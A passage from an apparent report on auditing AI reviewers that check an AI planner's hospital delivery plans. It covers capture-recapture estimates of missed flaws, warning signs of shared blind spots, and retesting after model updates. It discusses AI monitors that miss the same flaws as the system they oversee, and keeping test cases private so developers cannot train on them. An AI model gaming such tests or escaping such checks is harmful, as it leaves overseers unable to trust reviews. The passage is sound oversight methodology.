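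Citation errors were the hardest type to detect, and they most resemble the hospital's problem because a reviewer often has to consult something outside the document to find them. In astrophysics, Skepthical, which was required to read cited papers, found 47% of these errors, and no other system found more than 27%. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did. A hospital reviewer with access to road records may likewise never open them.

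The audit can't show whether AI reviewers share an AI planner's blind spots, because people wrote the papers. It also covers only 15 short papers from a single day in each field. But the method is affordable. Planting the errors, running the reviewers and scoring the results cost about $35 per paper in astrophysics and $27 in machine learning. A hospital would probably spend far more on the staff time needed to list real consequences.

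### Estimating what remains from the overlap

Capture–recapture estimates how many flaws remain from the overlap between two lists of flaws. Its estimate was far too low in Song's experiment. Biologists use the method to count animals such as fish. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers have used it for inspections since 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

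The method assumes that if the second reviewer found 80% of the flaws on the first reviewer's list, it also found 80% of all the flaws. The estimated total is again the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of flaws they share.

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) explains that this formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the inspectors' findings are independent. Shared blind spots violate both assumptions.

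Suppose a plan has 40 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and each reviewer finds any given easy flaw with probability 0.8 and any given hard one with probability 0.05. Each reviewer finds about 33 flaws (40 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.05). The lists share about 26 (40 × 0.8² + 20 × 0.05²), nearly all of them easy. The formula gives an estimated total of about 42. The reviewers have found about 40 between them, so the managers would conclude that only about 2 remain, when about 20 do.

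The large overlap shows only that the reviewers are good at finding easy flaws.

More elaborate versions allow for some flaws being harder to find than others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* recommends the jackknife, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. With four reviewers, the simplest jackknife estimates the number of remaining flaws as three-quarters of the number that exactly one reviewer found. In the same example, four reviewers would find about 44 flaws, including 4 or 5 that only one of them reported. The jackknife would estimate that about 3 remain, but the real number would be 16, because the hard flaws appear too rarely in the reviewers' lists for the calculation to account for them.

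The basic method can also overestimate the number of flaws. Suppose there are 30 transport flaws and 30 regulatory ones. One specialist finds 80% of the transport flaws and 10% of the regulatory ones, and another does the reverse. Their lists would have only about 5 flaws in common, and the formula would give a total of about 152 instead of 60.

El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. In one of their scenarios, two inspectors find 20 of 30 defects on average, and the formula estimates a total of about 22. The document would rightly pass if inspectors had to find at least 57% of defects, but it would also pass, wrongly, if they had to find 70%, because they would appear to have found about 90%. In their simulations, the version of the formula they recommend for two inspectors led to better decisions than never reinspecting documents.

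*Context Engineering* (2026) applies the method to a case of AI-assisted review in which one reviewer found nothing and the other found 12 flaws. A corrected formula gave a total of 12, which would mean none remained, but a reviewer that finds nothing provides no evidence about what the other missed.

Managers can treat the estimate as a minimum when reviewers do the same job and may share blind spots, so a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one isn't a reason to stop.

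### Warning signs in ordinary use

Between tests, managers can watch for signs that their reviewers have become too similar, such as near-total agreement, though this may only mean that recent plans were simple. To find out, staff can occasionally send the reviewers an old plan with a known serious omission, clearly marked in the managers' records so that nobody carries it out. If every reviewer approves it, their agreement on other plans deserves little trust.

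A second reviewer that stops adding confirmed findings is a more specific warning. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured this in reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The overlap between two reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. The number of new problems in a third review fell from 6.12 to 5.46 even though the average review raised slightly more problems, so counting findings per reviewer would have hidden the decline.

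Reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged reviews of the same paper. But overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, so detected AI use doesn't explain the whole increase. An AI model matched the problems, and matching errors could affect the trend. Hospitals can easily count overlapping problems in the same way during ordinary use.

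The most serious warning is a problem that appears after approval and that no reviewer or critic raised. Managers should count these problems per approved plan, not as a share of all problems. Staff usually fix what reviewers flag, so even after an excellent review, most problems that still occur will be ones nobody flagged.

The record of surprises can also give a rough idea of how many more kinds to expect. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) tests such an estimate for software. The estimate is the number of kinds of problem that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of problems recorded. If the hospital has recorded 40 delivery problems, and six kinds occurred only once, the chance that the next problem will be of a new kind is about 15%. In the paper's simulations, the estimate was slightly too high on average, which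 is safer than too low. But it doesn't measure how much harm new problems do, and it assumes that conditions stay the same, so a record from June to September would be little help in predicting problems caused by snow.

### When to repeat the test

The hospital should repeat the test whenever a supplier updates the planner, a reviewer or the summarizer, and whenever staff change the instructions or information these systems receive. Gusev cites research in which the content of AI critiques differed between versions of a model, so an update can change a reviewer's blind spots even if its name stays the same. The hospital also needs new test cases if it starts reviewing another kind of plan, such as staffing instead of deliveries.

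If the reviewer is the only thing that has changed, staff can reuse the list of natural misses and compare the old and new versions' results case by case. Suppose the new version misses 12 consequences that the old one caught and catches 3 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the managers should consider keeping the old version.

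If the planner has changed, the old list of misses is out of date, so the new planner has to write the plans again and staff have to record what it misses. An update might fix 30 of the 50 old misses and introduce 5 new ones, leaving 25. The reviewer's conditional miss rate on those 25 could be much higher than before, even though the plans are better. Some cases should stay private and unused until needed, because a developer could otherwise train a model on them.

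No test can cover consequences that nobody could have listed. Leaving them out probably makes the measured conditional miss rate too low, and adding more cases of the same kind won't correct it. If the vibration of a van on a gravel road spoils a new medicine, and nobody knows this yet, neither the reviewers nor the testers will mention it. The hospital can limit the harm by keeping the old storerooms usable through the first winter, so that it can reverse the change when such a problem appears.
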